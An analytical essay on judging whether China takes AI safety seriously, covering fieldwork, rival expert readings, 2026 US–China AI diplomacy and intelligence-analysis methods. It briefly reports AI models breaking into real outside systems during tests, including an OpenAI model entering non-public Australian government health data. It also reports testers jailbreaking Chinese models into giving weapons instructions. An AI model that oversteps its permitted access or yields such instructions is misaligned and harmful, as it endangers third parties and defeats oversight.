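*Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (Greitens and Truex, 2019) has the best figures on what happens to researchers. In 2018 Greitens and Truex wrote to 1,967 social scientists in Western countries and Hong Kong who worked on China, and 562 replied. About 9% said that the authorities had "invited them to tea", a euphemism for questioning, in the previous ten years. Archives had denied access to 26% of those who did archival research. Among those who did interviews or similar fieldwork, 17% had participants withdraw without explanation. About 5% had trouble getting a visa,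 and 2.5% reported brief detention or physical intimidation.

Most respondents (57%) had had no such experience, but 67% thought their research was sensitive. Chinese officials seldom told researchers directly where the limits were. They more often warned a Chinese colleague, so a foreigner who ignored the hint would put a friend at risk. Greitens and Truex found little sign that incidents had become more common under Xi, except for refusals of archival material. They suspected that much of the pressure came from local officials managing their own risks, in which case a police visit is weak evidence of Beijing's policy.

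In *Researching China in Hard Times* (2024), Truex doubted that these old figures still held after three years of closed borders. He had heard that a Western affiliation could be enough to make people decline an interview, and that those who accepted said less than they would have a decade earlier.

In March 2025, Ito, Lim and colleagues asked China scholars in Japan many of the same questions (*Research Constraints and Scholarly Response*, 2026). Of the 362 who gave usable answers, 27% had met at least one obstacle in the previous ten years. Rates for most kinds of incident were lower than Greitens and Truex had found, but this does not show that conditions had improved. Nearly half of the scholars in Japan worked on history, literature or philosophy, and only 35% had been to China for research since January 2020, while those who stay away do not encounter the police there.

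Some scholars stay away because of what happened to colleagues. Between 2013 and 2024 the Japanese press reported several cases of scholars from Japanese institutions whom China detained or who went missing on visits. In the survey, 29% said these cases had influenced their choice of methods, generally towards documents and away from interviews. Chinese officials seldom told economists that their work was sensitive, yet 14% of economists reported interrogation, detention or pressure, one of the highest rates. Ito and colleagues think this may be because Japanese economists traditionally do long local interviews. The danger depends partly on whether a researcher goes and interviews people, not only on the subject.

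### The case for going

In December 2025 Diao Daming, who chairs the diplomacy department at Renmin University in Beijing, criticised American research on China in a speech. Jia and Wang published it in English as *Diao Daming*. He said that older American scholars came to China out of curiosity, but that many younger ones start from vigilance. In his view, they rarely visit, know little of the language or history, and use data and models to fit Chinese institutions into American categories. He thought this trend was likely to cause crises.

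Diao gave no figures and did not mention archives, visas or detentions. Zichen Wang, one of the newsletter's editors, added a note that the shrinking room for fieldwork is "not solely an American-side story" and that Chinese research on America also has failings. Diao's account also does not fit the established scholars. In the 2018 survey, 38% had spent more than a year in China during the previous decade.

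It fits some people who advise governments better. Truex, who had no reason to flatter Beijing, complained that many of Washington's "China experts" have never been to China, speak no Mandarin and treat their ignorance as proof that they are untainted by Chinese ideas. He blamed them for leading policymakers to assume the worst about Chinese intentions and misread events inside China.

The more practical reason to go is that interviews can correct the written record, as they did when Singer and colleagues asked people how CnAISDA, China's AI safety network, worked in practice. Researchers can also check interviews against documents, as Hines did with the secret military journals. Hines's Soviet witnesses talked freely only as the Soviet Union was collapsing or after it had collapsed.

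### What hosts show their visitors

A short official visit is the weakest kind of fieldwork. *What the Engagement Debate Misses* (Li 2026) responds to two Asia Society analysts who wanted American policymakers to travel to China regularly again. Yaqi Li, who grew up in a small Chinese city and now works at a research institute in Singapore, agrees that they should go but doubts that they would understand much. The usual visitor flies to Beijing, Shanghai or Shenzhen, meets students who speak fluent English, hears think-tank scholars repeat something close to the official line and sees a technology company's slides. He goes home with the authority of someone who has seen the country, so his mistakes become harder to challenge.

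Li gives the example of a data industry park on the edge of Shanghai, where a single employee led his delegation through a huge empty hall and played promotional videos. Li recognised the style from school assemblies and wondered, but did not ask, whether the employee too had been brought in for the day. A visitor without his background might have counted the towers and reported a booming industry.

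Soviet hosts had carried out far worse deceptions. In 1944 the American vice-president, Henry Wallace, toured Kolyma, a region of forced-labour camps, and took it for a thriving frontier settlement. The authorities had taken down watchtowers and kept the prisoners out of sight. Wallace publicly admitted his mistake in 1952. Although he had visited Kolyma, he understood it less well than people who had only read émigré memoirs.

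Chinese experts who talk to foreigners are also unusual. They speak English, have permission to attend the meetings and often have careers that benefit from foreign contacts. The Allied ambassadors who misjudged Japan in 1918 relied too much on one such contact.

Critics of China scholars make a different objection, that people who need visas will avoid offending Beijing. In the 2018 survey, 68% called self-censorship a concern for the field. Nearly half had described their projects differently while in China, and 15.5%, or about 87 people, had dropped a project because it was too sensitive. Many said they kept quiet to protect the people who had talked to them, and Truex rejects the charge that the field as a whole is cowardly. Even so, the effect on readers is much the same, because they can allow for a cautious phrase in an article but cannot see the articles that nobody wrote. The Japanese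 scholars who considered their own work highly sensitive most often listed diplomacy, the military and security among their research topics. Someone studying whether China would keep an AI treaty would have to ask about all three.

### What contact has shown about AI

The longest-running unofficial channel on AI is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which began in October 2019 and has met twelve times. Li describes it in another essay, China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Private foundations pay for it, which may be why it survived the trade war and two changes of American president. The two groups have written a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. It is one of the few results of fieldwork that people who did not take part can use, and it helps translators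 with difficult words such as *anquan*.

AI scientists from both countries also meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which held five sessions after October 2023. At the Beijing session in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that AI developers should not cross, including systems that copy themselves without human approval and systems that help to develop weapons. Six months later, the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework mentioned AI that might copy itself. The drafters could have taken the idea from Western papers, so the meeting may not have influenced them. But the framework would have surprised a foreigner who attended the meeting less than one who waited for an official text.

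Li says that the scientists at these meetings also advise their governments, and that Western participants in joint work wonder whether a Chinese partner is giving his own opinion or the state's. If a participant is close to the state, his words are better evidence of official thinking but worse evidence of his own beliefs. A foreigner needs to decide which he wants to know before judging how frank the conversation was.

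Private conversations have also produced claims that Chinese documents would be unlikely to record, such as the complaint Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai about American talk of a race, and the newspaper report of DeepSeek's unpublished safety tests. Each rests on one person's word. The Chinese participant who complained had an interest in softer American language, and someone close to a company may want it to look responsible.

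A laboratory tour adds little unless the visitor knows what to look for. Ken Alibek learned something from his tour of American sites in 1991 because he had helped to run the Soviet biological weapons programme and knew what equipment such work needs. There is less to see of an AI company's safety work, which is mostly code, test results and arguments about whether to release a model. An engineer who has run safety tests could ask who reviews the results and when a result last delayed a release, while a member of Congress would probably learn only what the company chose to present.

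Surveys of Chinese AI researchers face the problems Millar described. He doubted that Soviet citizens would have answered political questions candidly at home, even with a perfect sample. Chinese researchers who work abroad are easier to reach, and Li calls the diaspora a badly underused source. But like the Harvard refugees, they are not typical of the people who stayed, so we could infer little about researchers in Beijing from the percentage of those abroad who fear loss of control. A large difference between former employees of two Chinese companies would be more informative, if similar people had left both.

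### Which of the four questions can it answer?

Fieldwork can reveal more about what agencies and companies will do than about the other three kinds of intention. Hundreds of engineers know whether their company tests its models and who can hold up a release. An analyst can question several of them separately and compare the answers. Junior officials know which rules their office enforces. Long residence helps here too, because a resident can go back to the same people after a policy changes.

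Fieldwork is a weaker guide to what the leaders believe about AI. Foreigners can meet advisers such as Xue Lan, who may know what worries the State Council, but an adviser can exaggerate how closely his superiors listen to him. Hines likewise depended on subordinates to learn what Brezhnev had believed.

It is even harder to learn from interviews what the leaders will order, because they may not have decided. Even Kataev could not tell Hines how Soviet leaders would have answered a small American attack. Interviews can show which ministries would resist an order to slow AI development, just as the exchange organisers learned which Soviet offices could overrule the others. This can make some orders look less likely, but it cannot predict which ones the leaders will give.

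Expert dialogues are the one form of fieldwork that can explore what China would accept in an agreement, since participants can discuss terms that no government has proposed. A Chinese expert risks little by approving of a proposal during a session, so his approval should not count for much. If he comes to the next session with detailed changes to a proposal for inspections, that is stronger evidence, because somebody in Beijing has probably read the proposal.

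## Why do analysts reach opposite conclusions from the same Chinese evidence?

Analysts who read the same Chinese documents, and sometimes interview the same people, disagree about whether Beijing is serious about AI safety. Some think Chinese concern about catastrophic risks is real and growing. Others think Chinese officials mostly mean political control when they talk about safety. Channing Lee of the think tank SCSP describes a contest inside the party-state between officials who want more control over AI and officials who want it to spread faster. Analysts in all these camps also argue about whether Chinese laboratories are trying to build AGI.

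### Concern that is real and growing

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment have made the best-known case that the concern is real. Their evidence is how Chinese texts have changed over time. That change has continued since they wrote, most visibly in the national safety framework's growing attention to loss of control. Officials wrote most of these texts for Chinese regulators and companies, and had little reason to feign concern to them.

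Sheehan argues only that the vague official idea of AI safety has begun to include foreign worries about existential risk, though some people read more into his claim. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went much further in 2025, writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", which China Media Project quotes with disapproval. An official list that puts loss of control alongside subversion and American export controls supports Sheehan's claim but not Clark's.

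Singer also pointed to the pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance, an association of Chinese AI developers and research bodies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and Huawei were among them. They promised to test their models, including by *red-teaming*, or trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Singer saw a "strong similarity" between Chinese and foreign thinking about safeguards against catastrophic risks, and "a surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries.

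A voluntary pledge is weak support for that conclusion. It shows what the companies thought it useful to promise, and many Western companies have dropped safety commitments they made at international summits. The pledge would be stronger evidence if the companies published their test results.

### Safety as political control

Alex Colville of China Media Project thinks Singer and Clark mistook shared vocabulary for a shared aim. Whatever a company's engineers think about catastrophe, the safety work the state makes them do starts with political content.

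In July 2025 Colville tested three Chinese models, from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, by asking them to recommend exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named no programmes and produced stock text about the government's efforts to protect the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, the Zhipu model answered that no such process had taken place. Colville notes that Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety.

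Colville's test shows that the companies built the Party's censorship into their products, which hardly anyone disputes. But Chinese law requires this of companies whether or not they worry about rogue AI, so the answers don't show which companies do. Colville asked only a few questions and did not look at what else the companies test for.

China Media Project later ran a more relevant test, in which Colville and his colleagues tried to get DeepSeek and Alibaba models to give instructions for making weapons and dangerous drugs. They report succeeding within about five minutes, using a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. OpenAI closed their accounts after they tried it once. DeepSeek reported in its technical papers that such tricks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models. The company said a separate control system made up for this, but that system was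 apparently on when the testers used DeepSeek's website.

This is better evidence, because one catastrophe Western researchers fear is AI helping someone build a biological weapon. It suggests that in late 2025 some leading Chinese companies were doing less than OpenAI to prevent misuse, but it does not show why. They may have cared less, or had fewer people and less money for the work. A research institute under China's industry ministry had just reported a similar weakness in Chinese models that write code, so at least one state body was not hiding the problem.

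Colville also argues that the government wants safety rules partly for their effect on foreigners. An official expert commentary on the second version of the safety framework said the framework would help "gain international trust" and prepare the way for Chinese AI to expand abroad. That is a fair reading of the commentary, but selfish reasons can still lead to real precautions, as when aircraft makers test their planes partly to win passengers' trust.

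China could still reverse its support for open models, although Colville thinks Xi's promise in November 2025 to deepen open-source cooperation makes that impossible. In December 2022 the same leadership dropped its zero-Covid policy within weeks, after defending it for almost three years. One possible reason for a reversal on open models is the risk, raised by Yoshua Bengio and other scientists, that anyone can misuse a powerful model once it is free to download.

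Colville and Singer can draw opposite conclusions from the same list of names. Two Chinese scientists who contributed to the chatbot standard had also written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer. Colville takes the overlap as a sign that the Party leads the work on safety and puts politics first. It could equally mean that people who worry about catastrophic risks are present when officials write binding rules. To choose between these explanations, an analyst would need to know what the two scientists proposed and whether the other drafters accepted it.

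### Control against speed

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, published on 29 September 2026, Lee sorts the ministries into those that lean towards control, such as state security, and those that lean towards speed. This avoids the common error of overrating a rival's unity, and it explains contradictions between Chinese documents without assuming that anyone is lying.

Some of Colville's evidence supports Lee's view at least as well as his own. Colville points out that provincial governments ignored environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s because Beijing also wanted growth. In 2025 a bicycle-hire company moved into self-driving cars and announced plans for 70,000 by 2027. One of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan that year, although national safety standards were in force. Officials can mean what they write about safety and still reward people who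 ignore it. Such cases are not unique to China, though. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and few people would judge Washington's views on advanced AI by that crash.

Lee's account is weak because it can explain almost any outcome. If Beijing tightens the rules, the control side has prevailed, and if it relaxes them, the speed side has. The theory can't be tested unless someone specifies in advance which ministry will prevail on which question.

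### Do Chinese laboratories want AGI?

For years several American experts insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning that neither its government nor its laboratories were spending heavily to build a machine that would outdo human experts in every field. Thompson found that they were becoming less certain by September 2026. The *South China Morning Post* had reported on a leaked transcript of a closed meeting in May between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. The transcript showed that Liang was devoted to building AGI.

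The transcript is useful because Liang was not addressing the public or foreign governments. But founders have reason to sound ambitious in front of investors, and DeepSeek and Moonshot had already publicly named AGI as their goal. Martin Chorzempa adds that executives at other Chinese companies have told investors they hope for recursive self-improvement. Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which would manage its own improvement without people.

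Chinese researchers may not mean the same thing by AGI as Americans do. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that many of them expect it to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine software that rapidly improves itself. Qian suggests that each country pictures the future it is best equipped to build, since China has factories and a shortage of advanced chips while the United States has chips and less manufacturing. She warns that both may therefore fail to recognise what the other is building. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk attributes the American picture to the science fiction that people who build AI in the West read when they were young.

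Even if Liang is sincere, his views are evidence about DeepSeek, not about Xi. Sheehan stresses that the government's main AI policy, "AI+", is about putting AI into manufacturing, research and other industries. An American who treats DeepSeek's ambition as a national plan would be making an error like that of the analysts who inferred Soviet strategy from the output of Soviet arms factories. But the Soviet arms industry often got what it wanted, and if Chinese laboratories persuade officials that AGI is close, the companies' aim could become the state's. The experts who ruled this out were also repeating an old mistake. In the 1960s, the agencies underestimated Soviet missile forces because they assumed that Soviet leaders had modest aims.

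### September 2026

American companies gave both governments reason to worry that month. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cyberattack capability under its own safety rules. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Five days later, the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), which lists these disclosures.

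By Saturday 12 September, news agencies were reporting Amodei's call to slow frontier development. He wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing the American lead over China.

On Sunday the magazine of China's internet regulator published an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, whose ministry handles counter-espionage. Articles for official magazines usually take longer than a day to prepare, and the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported no sign that anyone had timed the essay to answer the Americans. The Chinese financial site JRJ summarised the six risks Chen described.

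| Risk | Chen's examples | Do Western AI safety researchers share the concern? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political security | "Hostile forces" using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and turn people against one another | In part, as disinformation |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which speed up the search for software flaws | Yes |
| Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies mining Chinese data, Chinese users giving secrets to foreign AI products, and AI agents that outsiders can take over | In part, as the security of AI agents |
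| Unequal development | Export controls and closed AI systems that hold other countries back | No |
| Social order | Opaque algorithms, corrupted training data, and unclear responsibility for automatic decisions | Yes |
| Warfare | AI in intelligence and targeting during the American and Israeli conflict with Iran | Yes |

Loss of human control, the risk that Western researchers fear most, is not one of the six. An analyst who shared Colville's view would see the essay as support for it, both because of that omission and because the essay puts political security first. But the Party's national security doctrine treats political security as the foundation of all the rest, so a minister of state security would probably put it first whatever he thought of AI. The omission is stronger evidence, because Xi had spoken about human control in July and the regulator that runs the magazine supervises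 a framework that covers it. Chen's job may still partly explain the omission. Counter-espionage officers look for enemies, and an AI system that escapes control with no enemy behind it is outside their work. The executives in Dearborn and Simon's experiment similarly saw a company's problems through their own departments.

The essay also contains a good deal about development. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen tells officials to treat innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement". He credits this and other guidance to Xi. China Daily (2026), the English-language state newspaper, covered the essay under the headline *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, which is accurate but gives foreigners little idea of Chen's priorities.

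On Monday 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied to the Americans that all countries should promote open and inclusive development of AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of good global rules.

Journalists read his reply in two ways. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026), an article in the news outlet Semafor, presented it as a dismissal of the idea of slowing down. In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026), a Singaporean columnist took it to mean that Beijing wanted an equal part in setting the standards. Guo's sentence, as newspapers quoted it, does not mention slowing down, and even a Chinese government that wanted an equal pause would have rejected Amodei's plan.

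Trump and Xi met in Washington ten days later. They had agreed in May to start official talks on AI, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the plan in July, so the summit was not a response to Amodei or to the incidents that month. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi arrived, which Xinhua, China's state news agency, called candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). According to the Chinese account of the summit, which Stan (2026) describes in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump the two countries could continue the dialogue and work together to prevent misuse of AI.

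On 26 September the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthrough, though analysts valued the resulting working groups.

The White House and Chinese State Council announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), had almost identical wording. The White House referred to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and expected the exchange "in November 2026". The White House also said the two leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI, but Chinese officials kept writing "AI".

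### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November about what the dialogue would cover, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). China's public summary did not mention such testing.

Neither government had announced a date for a separate session of the dialogue by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also hadn't explained who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what a government should do after receiving a warning. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country might mistake the other's technical accident for an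 attack. In June an OpenAI model on a training exercise got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The published terms don't show whether either government would have to report a similar intrusion by one of its country's models.

Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific summit. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. It is unclear whether officials also held the dialogue's November exchange.

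At his meeting with Trump, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and repeated that AI must remain under human control, according to Xinhua (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told an interviewer that both he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what those would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump also spoke against global rules that might hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

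Xi asked for safety coordination and Trump resisted rules, but this doesn't show that China would slow down if Trump agreed to. Xi could call for coordination at little risk while he was confident that the Americans would not offer anything demanding.

Bessent went further the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that neither country should launch a major operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a promise would be more specific than anything Xi has said in public about loss of control. But Xinhua's account of the meeting did not mention military AI, and accounts of the September summit had also differed, over the name for AI. Until Beijing confirms the promise, Bessent's statement is mainly evidence of what he understood.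 Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### How the three readings fared

None of these analysts had published a forecast for September, so we can only test their readings against what someone who held them would have expected. Lee wrote after the summit and could take account of what had already happened.

People who agreed with Sheehan would have expected Chinese leaders to raise loss of control even while relations were tense and to agree to talk about it. Xi did so with Trump in September and again in November. They would not have expected the security minister to leave loss of control out of his list of the main risks, or the incident channel to remain so vague eight weeks after the announcement. They risk trusting friendly statements that Beijing can make without giving anything up, as Moscow did when it supported the ban on biological weapons. Garthoff, who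 learned about deterrence partly from Soviet diplomats, ran a similar risk. Most of the Chinese experts Sheehan's side hears from are used to speaking with foreigners.

Colville's reading fits Chen's essay, which warns about hostile propaganda and has little about rogue AI. But the reading does not explain why Chen's second risk was the hacking ability of two named American models, a danger that Anthropic and OpenAI also test for. Nor does it explain why Xi raised human control with an American president, since he does not need Washington's help to censor chatbots. Colville could answer that Xi wants influence over global rules and a reputation for responsibility. That is plausible, but in 1987 American agencies used much the same reasoning to call Gorbachev's new thinking partly propaganda, and a year later he announced that he would cut 500,000 troops.

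If Lee is right, we should see different parts of the government pushing for different policies. Chen warned that outsiders could take over AI agents that control people's devices, while other ministries were trying to get most of the country to use agents and similar products. But Chen, who belongs to the control side, also told officials that innovation comes first. Either the two sides are closer than Lee suggests, or all ministers have to repeat Xi's formula and avoid disagreeing in print. Outsiders who know about a dispute may still misjudge how it will end. Most Western analysts of the Soviet Union, for example, did not realise how often the arms industry won its disputes with the generals.

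September therefore did little to settle the argument. Suppose an analyst began the month thinking there was a 50% chance that China's leaders were seriously worried about losing control of AI. Worried leaders would agree to a dialogue and an incident channel, say, nine times in ten. Leaders who were not worried might still agree seven times in ten, because the arrangement requires little of them and makes China look responsible. The agreement should therefore raise the analyst's estimate to about 56%. Now suppose that the security minister would leave loss of control off his list six times in ten if the leaders were worried and nine times in ten if they were not. His essay should then lower the estimate to about 46%. Other analysts would choose other numbers, but they would need quite extreme ones to end the month certain.

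The analysts also disagree less than they seem to, because they are answering different questions. Sheehan mostly describes what worries Chinese experts and, increasingly, leaders. Colville describes what regulators now enforce, and Lee tries to work out which officials will decide. Chinese leaders could worry about losing control of AI and still enforce little except censorship and leave the industry ministry to set the pace. None of the three readings helps much in predicting which agreement China would sign.

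### The Chinese view of the Americans

Chinese commentators think Americans misread China. Xin Qiang, who helps to run Fudan University's Center for American Studies, told the Global Times that Washington's fear of being overtaken was distorting its AI policy. He said its focus on containing China might push safety and long-term risks aside. American politicians had made remarks that supported his argument. On 13 September Trump said that whoever wins the AI race "wins", and Speaker Johnson said that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety.

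Xin's argument is less useful as a guide to Chinese intentions. The Global Times prints such views because they suit the government, and American alarm about China could be excessive even if China did not intend to slow down. In the same article, Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, predicted that the United States would not be able to hold back Chinese AI. An American who believed him would have another reason not to slow down.

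Other Chinese writers misjudged American motives. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that state media and commentators thought the Trump administration had asked for talks on AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries, but the two leaders had agreed to the talks in May, two months before those partnerships. These writers were crediting China with influencing a rival's behaviour, a habit that Jervis noticed in governments generally.

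Not all Chinese experts are so suspicious. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a research centre at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising and thought the summit had made discussion of it more practical.

Talk of AI doomsday also seems remote and distinctly Western to many people in China, Lily Kuo reported in a September New York Times article, which The Straits Times reprinted as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). She suggested that Beijing might deal with a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. Confidence in such measures could make Chinese officials careless about a system that had already copied itself abroad, but also more willing than the Americans to shut one down at home.

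The two governments disagree most directly about chips. Bessent said in November that keeping the American technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and restricting chips is one way to keep it. Chen Yixin's essay lists such restrictions among the main risks of AI.

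## Which methods would make the assessment more reliable?

An analyst who takes Chen Yixin's essay as proof that Beijing means only political control when it talks about AI safety should be able to say how likely the essay would have been if Beijing also feared losing control of AI. Richards Heuer built a procedure for CIA analysts around such questions. Congress required American intelligence agencies to use such techniques in 2004, after the failures over the September 2001 attacks and Iraq. But *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that hardly anyone had tested whether they worked.

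### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer thought most analysts pick the answer that feels right, check whether the information supports it, and stop if it does. But the same information often supports other answers. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps for comparing all the answers at once, a technique usually called ACH.

Suppose the question is what Beijing would do if Washington offered a verifiable agreement to slow frontier AI development in both countries. In step 1, a group of people with different views lists the possible answers. Beijing might accept and comply, sign and cheat, refuse, or not yet have decided. Heuer warns against dropping an answer just because nothing supports it yet. His example is deception, which leaves little evidence when it is well planned. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is a good reason to keep "sign and cheat"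 on the list.

In step 2 the analysts list the evidence, including their own assumptions and the absence of anything they would expect to see. In step 3 they put the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then work one row at a time, marking whether the evidence is consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis. The last two rows below are imaginary.

| Evidence | Accepts and complies | Signs and cheats | Refuses | Undecided |
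| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xi says AI must stay under human control | C | C | C | C |
| Chinese companies keep building data centres | C | C | C | C |
| Officials propose detailed rules for inspecting data centres | C | I | I | C |
| Officials rule out any foreign inspection | I | C | C | C |

Heuer compares evidence like that in the top two rows to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness he has. Evidence is *diagnostic* when it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under the others. In Heuer's example, analysts judge whether Iraq will retaliate for the 1993 US bombing of its intelligence headquarters. Saddam Hussein's public statement is not diagnostic, because he might promise either course and do the opposite. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would be.

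In step 4 the analysts remove the rows that do not help and reword the hypotheses if necessary. In step 5 they go down each column and try to disprove its hypothesis, provisionally preferring the one with the fewest inconsistencies. In step 6 they ask which few items the conclusion depends on, and whether the rival could have planted them. In step 7 they report how likely each hypothesis is, and in step 8 they name future events that would show they were wrong.

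Mandel and colleagues use two imaginary hypotheses to illustrate a flaw in the counting rule in step 5. Analysts commonly score each item from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) and add up only the negative scores. Four items strongly support hypothesis A and one strongly contradicts it, so it gets −2. Hypothesis B has one item that mildly contradicts it and almost no other evidence for or against it, so it gets −1 and wins. A single contrary item seldom disproves a claim about what a government intends, even though one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white.

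### What happened when researchers tested it

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half of them, chosen at random, learned ACH in a half-day session before the test, and the other half learned it afterwards.

Everyone got the same puzzle. In an invented region with four tribes, a government has captured a man at random and wants to know his tribe. The analysts learned how large each tribe was, 12 facts about the man, such as his languages and whether he had a job, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. This was enough to calculate the answer with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The man had a 46% chance of being a Conda, 31% of being a Dengo, 15% of being a Bango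 and 8% of being an Acanda.

Nine of the 25 analysts who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) correctly chose the Conda (36%), as did eight of the 24 other analysts who gave an answer (33%). Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

Only three of the 25 ACH users took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 others. On the 12 facts alone, the man is very slightly more likely to be an Acanda than a Conda, but Conda is the right answer because the Conda make up 30% of the population and the Acanda only 5%. ACH has no step for *base rates*, the probabilities before anyone looks at the particular case. For an AI agreement, the base rate would be how often governments have agreed to limit a technology they thought vital and then complied. Nobody can calculate it from a few Soviet treaties, but an analyst who ignores it still implicitly assumes some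 base rate.

The trained analysts did not follow the procedure closely. Nineteen of the 25 added up the supporting evidence as well as the contradictory evidence, which improved on the official rule. Only one scored the evidence consistently, and nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own table. ACH did have one clear benefit. Fifteen of its users checked how their answer would change if an assumption were wrong, compared with one of the analysts who did not use it.

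Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities the same 50 people gave for the four tribes, which should have added up to 100%. The totals averaged 177% among ACH users and 154% among the rest. ACH users' figures were off by an average of 26 percentage points and the others' by 21, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a group. ACH users were much better at judging which facts were useful, but this did not make their answers more accurate.

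Simple arithmetic helped more. Adjusting each analyst's four figures to add up to 100% cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 analysts as well cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Part of this gain is mechanical, since averaging random numbers also reduced the error. An analyst who ignored every fact and gave each tribe 25% would have been wrong by only 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst after adjustment. But averaging more analysts also steadily improved the order in which they ranked the tribes, which did not happen with random numbers and is better evidence that the analysts knew something. Most of the reduction in error came from averaging just two or three people.

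Both papers report one experiment on one group of fairly new analysts. The puzzle was also unlike real intelligence work, since the captive could not lie and every number was exact. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are harder, and they see no reason why ACH should help more with them. But it might, because one purpose of ACH is to make analysts think of explanations they would otherwise overlook, and the puzzle gave them all four.

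Other tests have also given ACH little support. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier study of 24 people in which it reduced bias among novices but not among experienced analysts. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students either training in ACH or general information about bias, then asked them to assess a criminal case. The two groups reached similar views of the suspect's guilt, and only about a third of those trained in ACH used its table.

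Researchers are now trying such techniques with language models. *Before the Action* (2026) let 15 models choose from 12 analytic techniques, including ACH, while working on 988 cases. Another model did most of the judging, so a high score mainly reflects that model's judgment of the hypotheses. A model may still be an inexpensive way to find an explanation that a group of like-minded analysts has missed.

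People assessing China could keep Heuer's comparison of each piece of evidence against every hypothesis, and his check on which pieces matter most. They should drop his counting rule, start from a base rate, and have two or three people work separately, then average their answers.

### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, many people estimate the probability that particular events will happen by a set date, and the organisers score their forecasts. The usual measure, the Brier score, is in its simplest form the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so confident mistakes are penalised most. The scores give experts feedback that they otherwise seldom get.

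The US intelligence agencies sponsored such tournaments for four years. According to *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), less than an hour of training improved forecasters' scores by 6% to 11% compared with people who had none. That would lower a score of 0.200 to between 0.178 and 0.188. The gain was small but consistent. Practice and cognitive ability also improved accuracy.

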